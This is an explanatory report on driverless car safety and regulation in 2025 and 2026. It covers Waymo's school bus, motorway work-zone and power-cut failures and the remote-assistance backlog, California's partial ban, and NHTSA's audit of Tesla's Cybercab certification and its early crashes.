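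A regulator should still care about the average. Taking this fleet off the road because of the hazard would cause about 318 extra injury crashes a year if people drove the same miles. Keeping it away from the hazard would cause far fewer. The average also combines people who face different risks. The fleet's passengers get much of the benefit, while the people hurt in the two extra crashes may be road workers who never chose to ride in it.

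### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo with no one in the driver's seat approached a stopped school bus from a side street to the bus's right. The bus had its red lights flashing, its stop arm out and another arm extended in front to keep children clear of the bumper. The car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and drove away along its left side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing media coverage. It had only one incident on file, but reasoned from Waymo's mileage that there had probably been others.

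The school district in Austin, Texas, later documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six more, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then set off while a student was crossing the street.

Waymo explained the problem in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. This caused no known trouble until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had correctly recognised a school bus and stopped might calculate that it was in the bus's way and move off, because the software ranked clearing the road above staying still.

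Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles when an update to one part of the software stopped them from handling school buses correctly, which they had apparently been able to do before. The accumulated mileage did not protect against this kind of fault, but a company could catch it by repeating a fixed set of school bus tests before each release.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and installed a correction across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December the company's safety board decided to issue a recall, after reviewing information that included how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the new software, so the recall put the fault on the public record but did not change how the vehicles drove. Waymo reported no collisions and 12 citations.

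Meanwhile, the Austin school district, which had no power to compel Waymo, had asked it to stop driving while children were being picked up and dropped off. On 24 November, NHTSA emailed the company to ask whether it had done so (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem* reported that, according to the district, Waymo refused and its cars were "averaging 1.5 violations per week".

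When CBS News asked Waymo about the federal investigation, the company cited its overall record, including twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. That record would be a good argument against withdrawing the cars altogether, because people would then drive many of those trips themselves. It is a weaker answer to a request covering a few hours a day. The relevant figure for that request is how often a Waymo that meets a stopped school bus passes it, compared with how often a human driver does.

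In January 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that the cars safely handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" (Education Week, 2026). But an encounter could include following a moving bus, which doesn't test whether the car stops for a stopped one. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA had already asked for a better denominator, the number of times each car had met a stopped school bus. It also asked when the software or a remote assistant could decide to pass one.

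### Whether the school bus fix worked

The Austin district's letter counted five violations after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that the software was up to date, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those cars may still have been running the old version, since Waymo did not finish installing the correction until 17 November, but that does not explain what happened in January.

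On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this preliminary account.

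The car behaved correctly until a person gave it a wrong answer, so correcting the software's ranking of priorities would not have prevented this failure. A more cautious design might keep the car where it is whenever there is doubt about a school bus, since a wrong answer could kill a child and an unnecessary wait takes only a minute.

Five human drivers passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo moved. Human driving can therefore be a low standard, since a car that passed school buses as often as people do would still regularly break Texas law. It also seems reasonable to expect more of Waymo because it can correct its whole fleet in two weeks, which nobody can do with human drivers.

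In November 2026, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo completed the fix. The query will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026".

The fix may have reduced violations even though most of the incidents came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it. If NHTSA counted incidents until it opened the query, the period after the fix contained roughly 38 weeks of school. At a constant weekly rate, about four-fifths of the violations would then have occurred after the fix. The rate could have fallen by up to three-quarters, and most violations would still have occurred in the later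 period. The later incidents do show that the fix was incomplete, but NHTSA would need to know how many stopped buses the cars encountered to measure how far it fell short.

Waymo's point about citations is some evidence that later changes worked better than the first one. But police issue citations only for violations they learn about and decide to pursue. Waymo says it found its first known failure, on 22 September 2025, through its own monitoring, without a citation. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Counts of violations from the cars' recordings would be more persuasive.

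The NTSB is still investigating the Austin incidents and intends to recommend ways of preventing them.

### The child struck in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 at about 8.30 a.m., a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned a corner. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite direction. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road through the gap in front of it. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

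The car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Waymo said the car braked to less than 6 mph before hitting the student, and that in its model of the crash an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If the model is right, her injuries were probably less severe than they would have been with an attentive human driving.

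Waymo's comparison assumes that the imaginary driver is going as fast as the Waymo car when the child appears, so it tests reactions but not caution. A sensible driver slows down beside a line of cars outside a school because a child may step out from between them. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car had been careful enough, given the time of day and the children nearby.

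The car might have stopped before reaching the girl if it had started braking from 15 mph instead of 17. Under equally hard, steady braking, the distance needed is proportional to the difference between the squares of the starting and final speeds. That difference is 253 for slowing from 17 mph to 6 (17² − 6²) but only 225 for stopping from 15 mph (15²), so the stop would have taken a shorter distance. The calculation is rough, because real braking is not perfectly steady and a slower car would have arrived at a slightly different moment. It does suggest that the investigation should focus on the choice of speed. The federal investigators had published no conclusion by late November.

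### Into closed motorway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on motorways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, then in Miami in May 2026 and Austin in September, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Motorways have no traffic lights and few pedestrians, which makes much of the driving easier. But the people on foot there are often road workers, who have little time to get clear if a car enters their lane at speed.

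Waymo has listed 24 occasions in 2026 on which its cars drove into closed motorway lanes or work zones.

| Dates in 2026 | Cars entering | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 and 19 April | 6, in Phoenix | Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had better information about closures |
| 18 May | 7, in the Bay Area | Waymo paused motorway rides, filed a recall in June and began to resume on 25 June |
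| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Waymo narrowed the conditions for motorway driving on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | California banned driverless Waymos from its motorways on 11 November, and Waymo paused rides elsewhere |

Waymo's cars drove past signs closing the slip roads in Phoenix and between the cones in the Bay Area. According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had failed to recognise the work zones, had given too much weight to avoiding other motorway hazards, or both. The second fault resembles the one at school buses, where a reasonable secondary aim overrode a rule that should have come first.

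One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News about a similar trip in May. He could see construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and the car sped up. Police chased it, and it eventually left the motorway for a residential street.

The June recall covered 3,871 cars. Waymo changed the software to recognise work zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when the car might be in one. It also improved its tracking of planned closures and let its remote staff do more to help. Waymo sent NHTSA the first version of the recall on 17 June, describing the remedy in one sentence and promising an update. Eight days later, it began letting the cars back onto motorways. The recall system did not require Waymo to show anyone beforehand that the changes worked.

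Waymo's authority then continued to grow. On 14 August, the CPUC (2026) approved a filing on its paid driverless service. That month the company expanded its California service area, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026), and in September it began offering motorway rides in Austin. The incursions resumed in October.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed work zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. It moved onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it. Waymo tightened its limits that day, but three more cars drove into a coned-off work zone on 9 November, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an account of the recall filing in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong.

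Waymo stresses that none of these incursions caused a collision or an injury. That is reassuring up to a point, but by the same formula as before, 24 incidents without a collision rule out only a collision rate above about one in eight, with 95% confidence. Even this overstates the evidence, because several cars often made the same mistake at the same place, so the incidents are not independent.

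The seven cars that entered Bay Area work zones on one day also show how a fleet differs from human drivers. Human drivers mostly make their own mistakes, and one who follows the cones correctly may guide those behind. Cars with the same software are likely to repeat an error wherever the same conditions arise, but the company can restrict them all at once, as Waymo did in May and again in November.

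### Two more recalls

On 19 November, Waymo filed a new recall over closed motorway lanes, covering all 4,488 of its driverless cars. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo's only remedy so far is to keep the cars off motorways.

The second recall concerned police directing traffic by hand. In May, a Waymo stopped correctly at an officer's signal. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, and when the junction ahead looked clear, the car moved off and collided with another vehicle. The software apparently failed to retain the officer's instruction once the officer was out of sight. Uber's software in Tempe had a related fault, as it discarded its data on Elaine Herzberg's movement whenever her classification changed. Waymo finished installing a correction on 6 November.

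Flooding had exposed another gap in the spring. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that might slow down for a flooded lane on a faster road but not stop. Waymo called the November recalls "standard steps" in refining its technology, as quoted in Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Finding and reporting such faults is better than hiding them, and Waymo compares well with Cruise in this respect. But the sequence also means that Waymo was learning about several foreseeable hazards after it had put driverless cars on the road.

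### California's partial ban and the police notices

California's DMV amended Waymo's deployment permit on 11 November and made the change public six days later. It found that Waymo's driverless motorway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered active work zones. The order bars Waymo from running or testing driverless cars on any motorway in the state but does not affect city streets. Waymo stopped motorway rides in its other markets on the same day but continued tests with trained specialists at the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

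The department also said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action over the May incidents. CBS News does not identify the restriction. It may have been a condition the department imposed or one of the limits Waymo set for itself.

A partial ban fits the evidence much better than the outright suspension of Cruise's driverless permits in 2023. Waymo has a good record on city streets but a bad one at motorway closures, so the DMV withdrew Waymo's authority only on motorways. Suspending a whole service that many people rely on is also hard to justify before anyone gets hurt, whereas the DMV could order this narrower restriction without waiting for a collision. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told the *New York Times* that the restriction was a firmer response than regulators had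 shown before.

The restriction still has drawbacks. Koopman pointed out that Waymo needs motorways to compete for airport trips. Some passengers will take longer routes through city streets, and others will use cars with human drivers. If Waymo's cars are safer than people on open motorways, the ban could cause some crashes as well as prevent some. A narrower order might have barred the cars only from motorways with planned closures, but Waymo had tried after April to improve how its cars handled such closures, and further incursions followed.

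Police in California previously had no driver to cite when a driverless car committed a moving violation. AB 1777, a state law passed in 2024 that took effect in July 2026, lets them issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. News outlets often call this a ticket, as ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026) does, but it is mainly useful as evidence for the DMV, which can restrict or suspend a permit. A fine of a few hundred dollars would matter little to Waymo, but repeated notices about the same behaviour could lead the DMV to restrict its service.

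The notices depend on an officer seeing the violation, so they will undercount failures, much as school bus citations do. The DMV cited particular incidents when it explained the November ban, and CBS News does not mention any notices. It is too early to judge how much the notices will add to companies' own reports.

The law and the DMV's April 2026 rules also let emergency officials declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave or avoid. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to comply, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A company whose cars break the restriction may put its permit at risk, Sierra Daily News reports. This should help at a large fire or a long road closure, but it would have been of little use on Interstate 280, where the patrol cars were moving along the motorway and a Waymo behind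 them had to interpret their movements within seconds.

Before the DMV lifts the ban, Waymo must demonstrate that its cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other situations. The department has not said publicly how many successful encounters it will require, or whether Waymo must repeat the demonstration after a major software update. More motorway miles alone would be weak evidence, because most of them contain no closed lanes. On 30 November, the motorway rides were still suspended while Waymo worked on a permanent fix.

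## The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo had programmed its taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed thousands of dark junctions that day. Many of the taxis that stopped were waiting for a member of staff, hundreds or thousands of miles away, to confirm that they could go.

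### What remote assistants do

In this arrangement, called remote assistance, the staff advise the car but usually do not steer it. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they used such staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that its specialists advise a lorry much as a dispatcher advises a human driver. In its reply, Waymo rejected a comparison with aircraft dispatchers because its assistants do not follow any car through its journey.

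A Waymo car sends a request when its software meets an ambiguous situation, sometimes even when it could confidently carry on. The request goes to an available assistant certified for that kind of question. Some requests are simple, such as checking whether the car is clean, while others call for a path around an obstacle. The assistant replies, the software accepts or rejects the advice, and the assistant becomes available again. Waymo says that an answer takes seconds on average, and that the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an answer arrives. Zoox's staff can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and see what the car is about to do.

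In remote driving, by contrast, a person controls the car from a distance, so a delay in the video can cause a crash. Waymo has a tool that lets staff prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but says it has used the tool only in training. Tesla gives its staff more control, letting them drive a stuck robotaxi at up to 10 mph as a last resort, which may save waiting for someone to reach it.

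### How the evening went

In early January, Waymo would not say how many of its cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo (2026) released some figures on 30 January in a filing to the CPUC, the state's utilities commission. It reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in which they could not proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, about 63, staff had to retrieve the car by hand.

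The timeline below combines Waymo's filing with the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) and the mayor's text messages, which Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) describes. The agency replied on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Noon | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
| 2.20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
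| About 3 p.m. | Emergency dispatchers start calling Waymo's hotline for first responders |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests to remote assistants rise far above normal |
| 5.28 p.m. | Emergency staff ask Waymo to move a car that is blocking an ambulance |
| 5.43 p.m. | Dispatchers report a Waymo blocking Grant Avenue, near another fire |
| 5.46 p.m. | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's chief executive about a blocked fire engine |
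| 5.55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of stalled cars than at any other time |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. A stalled Waymo also held up a city public transport vehicle for 41 minutes. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

SFCTA, the county transportation authority, probably mistook Waymo's count of stops for a count of cars when it said that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. The count also includes stops in ordinary traffic, and Waymo gave no figure for a normal Saturday to compare it with. The city's own records list 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Both numbers are probably too low, because city workers had more urgent work than filing reports.

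Waymo told the CPUC that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first few hours. That may be true of the fleet as a whole, although firefighters had moved one of its cars by then. It is unclear why the requests surged at about 5 p.m. The sun set around that time, and dark signals may be harder to interpret at night, but Waymo does not offer this explanation.

CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* attributes the problem instead to a mobile network failure that cut the cars off from their base. The better supported explanation is a backlog of requests, which Waymo cited both in its filing and when city supervisors questioned its representatives in March.

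### How one event overloads the staff

The figures in this illustration are invented. The smallest team that can keep up with a fleet's requests is:

staff needed = cars × requests per car per minute × minutes of staff time per request

Suppose 800 cars each send a request once every 200 minutes, and each request takes a minute of staff time. Four requests arrive per minute, so the company needs at least four assistants. If the cars run into difficulties independently of one another, the requests will rarely bunch together, and all the members of a ten-person team would be busy at once less than 1% of the time.

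Then the traffic lights fail, and the same cars each send a request every 10 minutes. That makes 80 requests per minute, so the company needs at least 80 assistants. In the first 10 minutes, the cars send about 800 requests and the team of ten answers 100. If each car waits for its answer, about 700 are then stopped in the road.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several safeguards that seemed independent. Waymo told the supervisors that the surge in requests had also slowed its answers on the hotline, so the city could not get through when it most needed cars moved. Waymo's depots had lost power too.

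Stalled cars can also make the jam worse. Some robotaxis were blocking others, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system presents each car as a separate problem.

### What Waymo changed

Three days after the power cut, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) said the company had introduced its confirmation checks as a precaution in its early days and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars the reason for the dark signals and reduces their requests for confirmation. A sudden rise in these requests also triggers an internal alert. Waymo told the supervisors that it had given its hotline staff more training and begun to sort problems by urgency.

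Cutting the number of requests is much cheaper than keeping 80 people on hand for an emergency. Whether it is as safe depends on how often an assistant would have told the car to wait. If staff nearly always said yes, the checks added little safety, but Waymo has not published how often they did. It says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but not how many of those crossings a person had approved.

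Waymo could also change what a car does when nobody answers its request for help. Its letter to Markey says a car that loses its connection altogether can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. On 20 December, the cars still had a connection, so they waited at the junction for their turn to get an answer. Aurora says its trucks will pull off the road safely if nobody responds, whatever the reason. This would not always work for a robotaxi in a city, which may have nowhere to pull over without crossing the junction it has asked about.

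Zoox told Markey that it monitors its assistants' workload and will reduce the number of robotaxis available if the assistants are overstretched. Waymo took about 55 minutes from the start of the surge to suspend its service. The suspension stopped new trips but did not by itself move the cars already stuck.

### What Waymo told Congress

Some of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, as its chief safety officer revealed at a Senate hearing on 4 February, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo's letter to Markey, dated 17 February, gave more detail:

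- About 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars.
- They work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, with about half of them in each country.
- Only staff in the United States handle collisions and deal with the police.
- Every assistant must hold a driving licence and have a clean record, but those in the Philippines hold Philippine licences. Waymo trains them in local American road rules.
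- A signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an American centre, and 250 milliseconds for the centres abroad.

Waymo withheld the number of requests for help its cars make, details of any crashes or near misses in which remote assistance played a part, and the ratio of assistants to cars, calling these trade secrets. None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often their staff help the cars.

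*Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on his investigation, argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. It also criticises Waymo for using staff abroad, who have longer delays and no American licence. Waymo had already made its case in *Advice, not control* (2026), a blog post that accompanied its letter. The post says that the assistants only advise and that their connections to the cars are as fast as the blink of an eye.

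Waymo is right that these people are not driving its cars, since 70 of them could not drive a fleet of thousands. But its figures show little about how often the cars need help. With 70 people on duty at all times, the team works 11,760 hours a week. The fleet drives about 4 million miles in that time, or 340 miles for each staff hour. If each answer took 30 seconds, which is a guess, a fully occupied team could answer one question for every three miles the fleet drives. The true rate may be far lower, and Waymo could resolve the uncertainty by publishing it.

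The extra tenth of a second of delay from the Philippines matters little when an answer takes several seconds anyway. Markey's complaint about licences is stronger, because assistants may have to judge questions about American traffic law. But assistants in America can get these questions wrong too. The one who wrongly cleared a Waymo to pass a school bus in Austin in January 2026 was in Michigan.

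### What remote staff cannot catch

Remote assistance works best when a car detects a situation its software can't resolve and can wait safely for an answer. A person can often tell at a glance what a hand-written road sign means or whether a parked lorry is about to move. Remote assistance therefore lets a company run cars on streets where the software alone would get stuck.

Remote assistance offers little protection against mistakes that the car does not register. Unlike the safety driver in Uber's test car, who was supposed to notice what the software had missed, Waymo's assistants do not watch the cars for trouble. If the software wrongly treats a closed motorway lane as open, it may never send a request for help. Waymo also says it did not design remote assistance to avoid collisions, which happen too quickly.

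All the companies told Markey that their software would reject dangerous advice. This safeguard is useful if an assistant suggests a path and a cyclist then rides into it, because the car can detect the cyclist. It works less well when the car has sent the assistant a question that its own software could not answer. In Austin, the car acted on the assistant's wrong answer.

### Rules on staffing and emergency access

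California adopted new rules in April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists several that bear on the power cut:

- Companies must respond within 30 seconds when first responders contact them through a two-way link.
- First responders must be able to override a car and move it by hand.
- Remote assistants must meet standards for licensing and training.
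- Companies must report when their cars become immobilised.
- The department can limit the size of a company's fleet when public safety requires it.

The California DMV's deployment rules apply the requirements for remote staff to cars in public service as well as test cars. The department did not mention a minimum number of assistants per car in its announcement.

A 30-second limit for answering calls should end 53-minute calls, but a company can answer quickly and still be slow to move its car. Emergency staff asked Waymo at 5.28 p.m. to clear the way for the ambulance, and at 5.55 they called again to ask when its field team would arrive. The two-minute limit for directing cars out of an emergency zone has a similar weakness. The city sent two messages telling companies to avoid the area of the Grant Avenue fire, but 21 minutes after the first, a dispatcher was still on hold about the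 car blocking the street.

San Francisco asked the CPUC to go further and require companies to write emergency plans that grow with their fleets, consult the city on them and test them in joint exercises. It also wants the number, length and location of stops made public. Waymo had said in its January filing that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission's current rulemaking needed to address. The city has the better case, partly because Waymo had an earlier warning. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers called the hotline five times without an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

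Senator Edward J. Markey's report found no federal standards for remote assistance. His office announced that he had asked NHTSA to investigate and was working on a bill. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, said that federal rules should require backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure. In the same article, Philip Koopman said that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake. An earthquake would be a harder test because it could bring down the mobile network and block roads as well as cut the power.

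California's emergency response provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. Three days later, stalled Waymo cars contributed to gridlock during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Mayor Lurie then asked the state's transportation secretary for statewide standards covering major events and emergencies. A federal lawmaker had also intervened by the end of the month. Pho (2026), in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, describes proposed national standards intended to keep robotaxis out of first responders' way.

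## Tesla's Cybercab and the British alternative

California's regulators have learned much of what driverless cars cannot do after allowing them on the road. Governments differ over how much a company should have to show beforehand, and to whom. In the United States, the manufacturer itself certifies that its vehicle meets federal standards. Tesla did this for the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, and began charging for rides in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. Britain passed a law in 2024 that will require companies to satisfy the government first, but ministers plan to have the full scheme running only in the second half of 2027.

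### What a manufacturer certifies

A manufacturer may use physical tests, simulations or engineering analysis to show that a vehicle meets the federal standards. Once it has certified a model, it can start selling it without anyone's approval. NHTSA enforces the standards afterwards by testing some cars and investigating certificates that look doubtful.

This system, known as self-certification, suits things that an engineer can measure. Congress required in 1966 that the standards be objective, so that a company and a regulator testing the same car should get the same result. Stopping distance and headlamp brightness are easy to test this way. It is much harder to write a repeatable test of whether a driver will realise that a line of cones closes the lane. For decades this hardly mattered, because the driver was a person examined and licensed by a state. No federal standard requires an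 equivalent examination when software does the driving.

Tesla's certificate therefore concerns the Cybercab's equipment and is not evidence of how well the car drives. The car could run red lights even if the certificate is correct in every detail, and breaking a rule about pedals would not mean that it drives badly.

Texas adds a light check of its own. Since May 2026, a company has needed state authorisation to run a commercial driverless service. The company must state that its vehicles can obey traffic law, can reach a safe stop if the system fails, and either meet federal standards or are covered by an exemption. It must also file a plan for emergency crews. The state's power to suspend the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public is useful, but the state does not test the driving before launch. It relies on the company's statement for federal compliance, so Tesla's own certificate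 supports both approvals.

### The audit of Tesla's certificate

NHTSA opened an audit, AQ26002, on the day the service began. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the audit covers about 1,000 vehicles and examines the process and data behind the certificate, including how far Tesla relied on its own decision that some standards do not apply to the car. Condon's *Federal regulators are investigating Musk’s new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch* (2026) explains that regulators investigate only certifications they believe might break the rules.

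A week later, the agency ordered Tesla to answer 21 requests under oath. The hardest concerns Standard 135, under which the brakes "shall be activated by means of a foot control", because the Cybercab has no foot control. Other requests concern mirrors, the display that shows which gear the car is in, and turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns back. Tesla has no exemption from the standards, and Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026) adds that NHTSA said in 2022 that it would probably have to change its standards further before a maker without an exemption could sell a vehicle that only software can drive.

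Tesla might argue that a rule about a foot control assumes a human driver and does not apply without one. That is sensible as policy, since a taxi passenger is not there to brake. The argument is weaker as a reading of current law, because NHTSA has proposed changing the rule, which would hardly be necessary if it already exempted driverless cars.

NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had fitted the Cybercab with temporary controls for certification and then removed them. Doing so could be a separate problem, because federal law bars manufacturers from disabling required safety equipment. Tesla's guide for emergency crews says some Cybercabs have steering wheels and pedals, but those are mostly engineering and test cars, and they do not show how Tesla certified the rest.

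NHTSA first wanted answers by 30 September. Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until 30 October, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*. Tesla met that deadline, but its public reply was a single sentence declaring the whole file confidential. NHTSA's chief counsel can require a public version. Test data may well be a trade secret, but it is harder to see why Tesla should be able to withhold which public safety standards it thinks it can ignore.

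The emergency guide is the only substantial document Tesla left open. According to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*, the guide says the car's operating conditions include highways, city streets and country roads, in moderate rain, fog or snow. The paid service has so far kept mainly to slow streets in limited areas, so the public can see results from only a small part of the operational design domain Tesla describes. Fog is an especially awkward condition to include while NHTSA is investigating how Tesla's driver assistance software copes with it. RTTNews' *NHTSA Orders Tesla To Answer Questions On Cybercab Certification* (2026) reports that the agency has asked for the Cybercab's actual limits on speed, area and time of day.

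NHTSA has not said that the Cybercab breaks any standard. If the agency found that it did, Tesla could not fix the problem with a software update, as it did with Autopilot's warnings in 2023, because adding a pedal requires new hardware. Tesla would have to change the cars, win an exemption or persuade the agency that the breach was too minor to matter.

### Why Tesla did not ask for an exemption

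Zoox had already tried Tesla's approach in 2022, when it self-certified a vehicle without manual controls. NHTSA then opened an investigation. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) describes a standoff of about two years before Zoox agreed to seek an exemption. Zoox applied in August 2025, NHTSA (2026) asked for public comment the following March, and the exemption took effect on 31 July.

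Tesla's present fleet would fit within Zoox's limit of 2,500 vehicles a year, but Elon Musk plans to build Cybercabs by the million. Tesla may also expect the rules to change before the dispute has to be resolved. Its engineering chief, Lars Moravy, told investors that the company had "a great relationship" with the head of NHTSA.

NHTSA is working on eight changes to the standards, including those for brake pedals, wipers, lighting and mirrors. It hopes to finish in the coming months and says the existing standards apply until then. The proposed brake rule would require a driverless car without a pedal to stop within the same distances as a car with one. Primary Ignition thinks the rule is unlikely to take effect before 2028. The planned requirements for driving behaviour are separate, as EVwire notes, so finishing the equipment rules would legalise cars like the Cybercab without settling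 whether they drive well enough.

On 3 December, Musk said Tesla would sell "a few" Cybercabs to private owners that month, for $29,990 each plus $299 a month for the software. Levin, in *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says*, quotes him as saying that Tesla had not finished the software that keeps an owner's car from getting stuck where it can't be rescued. Tesla expected to finish it within a week or two. A robotaxi company can send staff to a stranded car, but a private owner may have no way to move a car that has no steering wheel.

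### The school zone petition and the first crashes

Members of the public can petition NHTSA to look for a defect, and one petitioner alleges that Tesla's taxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petition, DP26010, covers both Cybercabs and the Model Ys in Tesla's taxi service. NHTSA received it on 23 September and opened it for evaluation on 9 October. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists three links to video footage as evidence, and no crashes or injuries.

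Three videos can't show how often the cars speed, and opening a petition means only that the agency will decide whether to investigate. By law it has 120 days from receiving the petition to decide, which would make the deadline January 2027. But the allegation is easy to test, because Tesla knows where its cars drove and how fast, and schools publish the hours when their lower speed limits apply. Driving past a school during those hours is also a predictable daily situation that an examiner could have included in a driving test before launch.

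By mid-November, federal data contained eight crashes involving Cybercabs (UA.News, *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*; AutoGuide, *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*). Tesla reported four as crashes of an automated driving system and the other four as crashes of a driver assistance system with a test driver.

| System | Place | Speed | What happened |
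| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated | Austin | 5 mph | Drove into a large, water-filled pothole, with a safety monitor aboard |
| Automated | Austin | Stopped | A vehicle backing out of a parking space hit it |
| Automated | Austin | Stopped | A pickup truck ran into the back of it |
| Automated | Austin | Up to 3 mph | With a passenger aboard, drove over a concrete edge and a pavement, then off a kerb |
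| Test driver | Philadelphia | 53 mph | Collided with a car on a highway; injuries unknown |
| Test driver | Austin | 5 mph | Collided with an SUV; one person went to hospital with a minor injury |
| Test driver | Lehi, Utah | 11 mph | Collided with an SUV at a junction; one minor injury |
| Test driver | Tampa | Stopped | Collision with a car; damage only |

The crashes in automated mode were minor, and two were plainly someone else's fault. The car that crossed the pavement is more worrying than its speed suggests, because a driving error is least excusable there. Tesla redacted its descriptions of the four crashes with test drivers, so outsiders cannot tell who or what caused them. Those four crashes do show that Tesla was still testing the model at highway speed, with a person at the wheel, in the month it began selling driverless rides.

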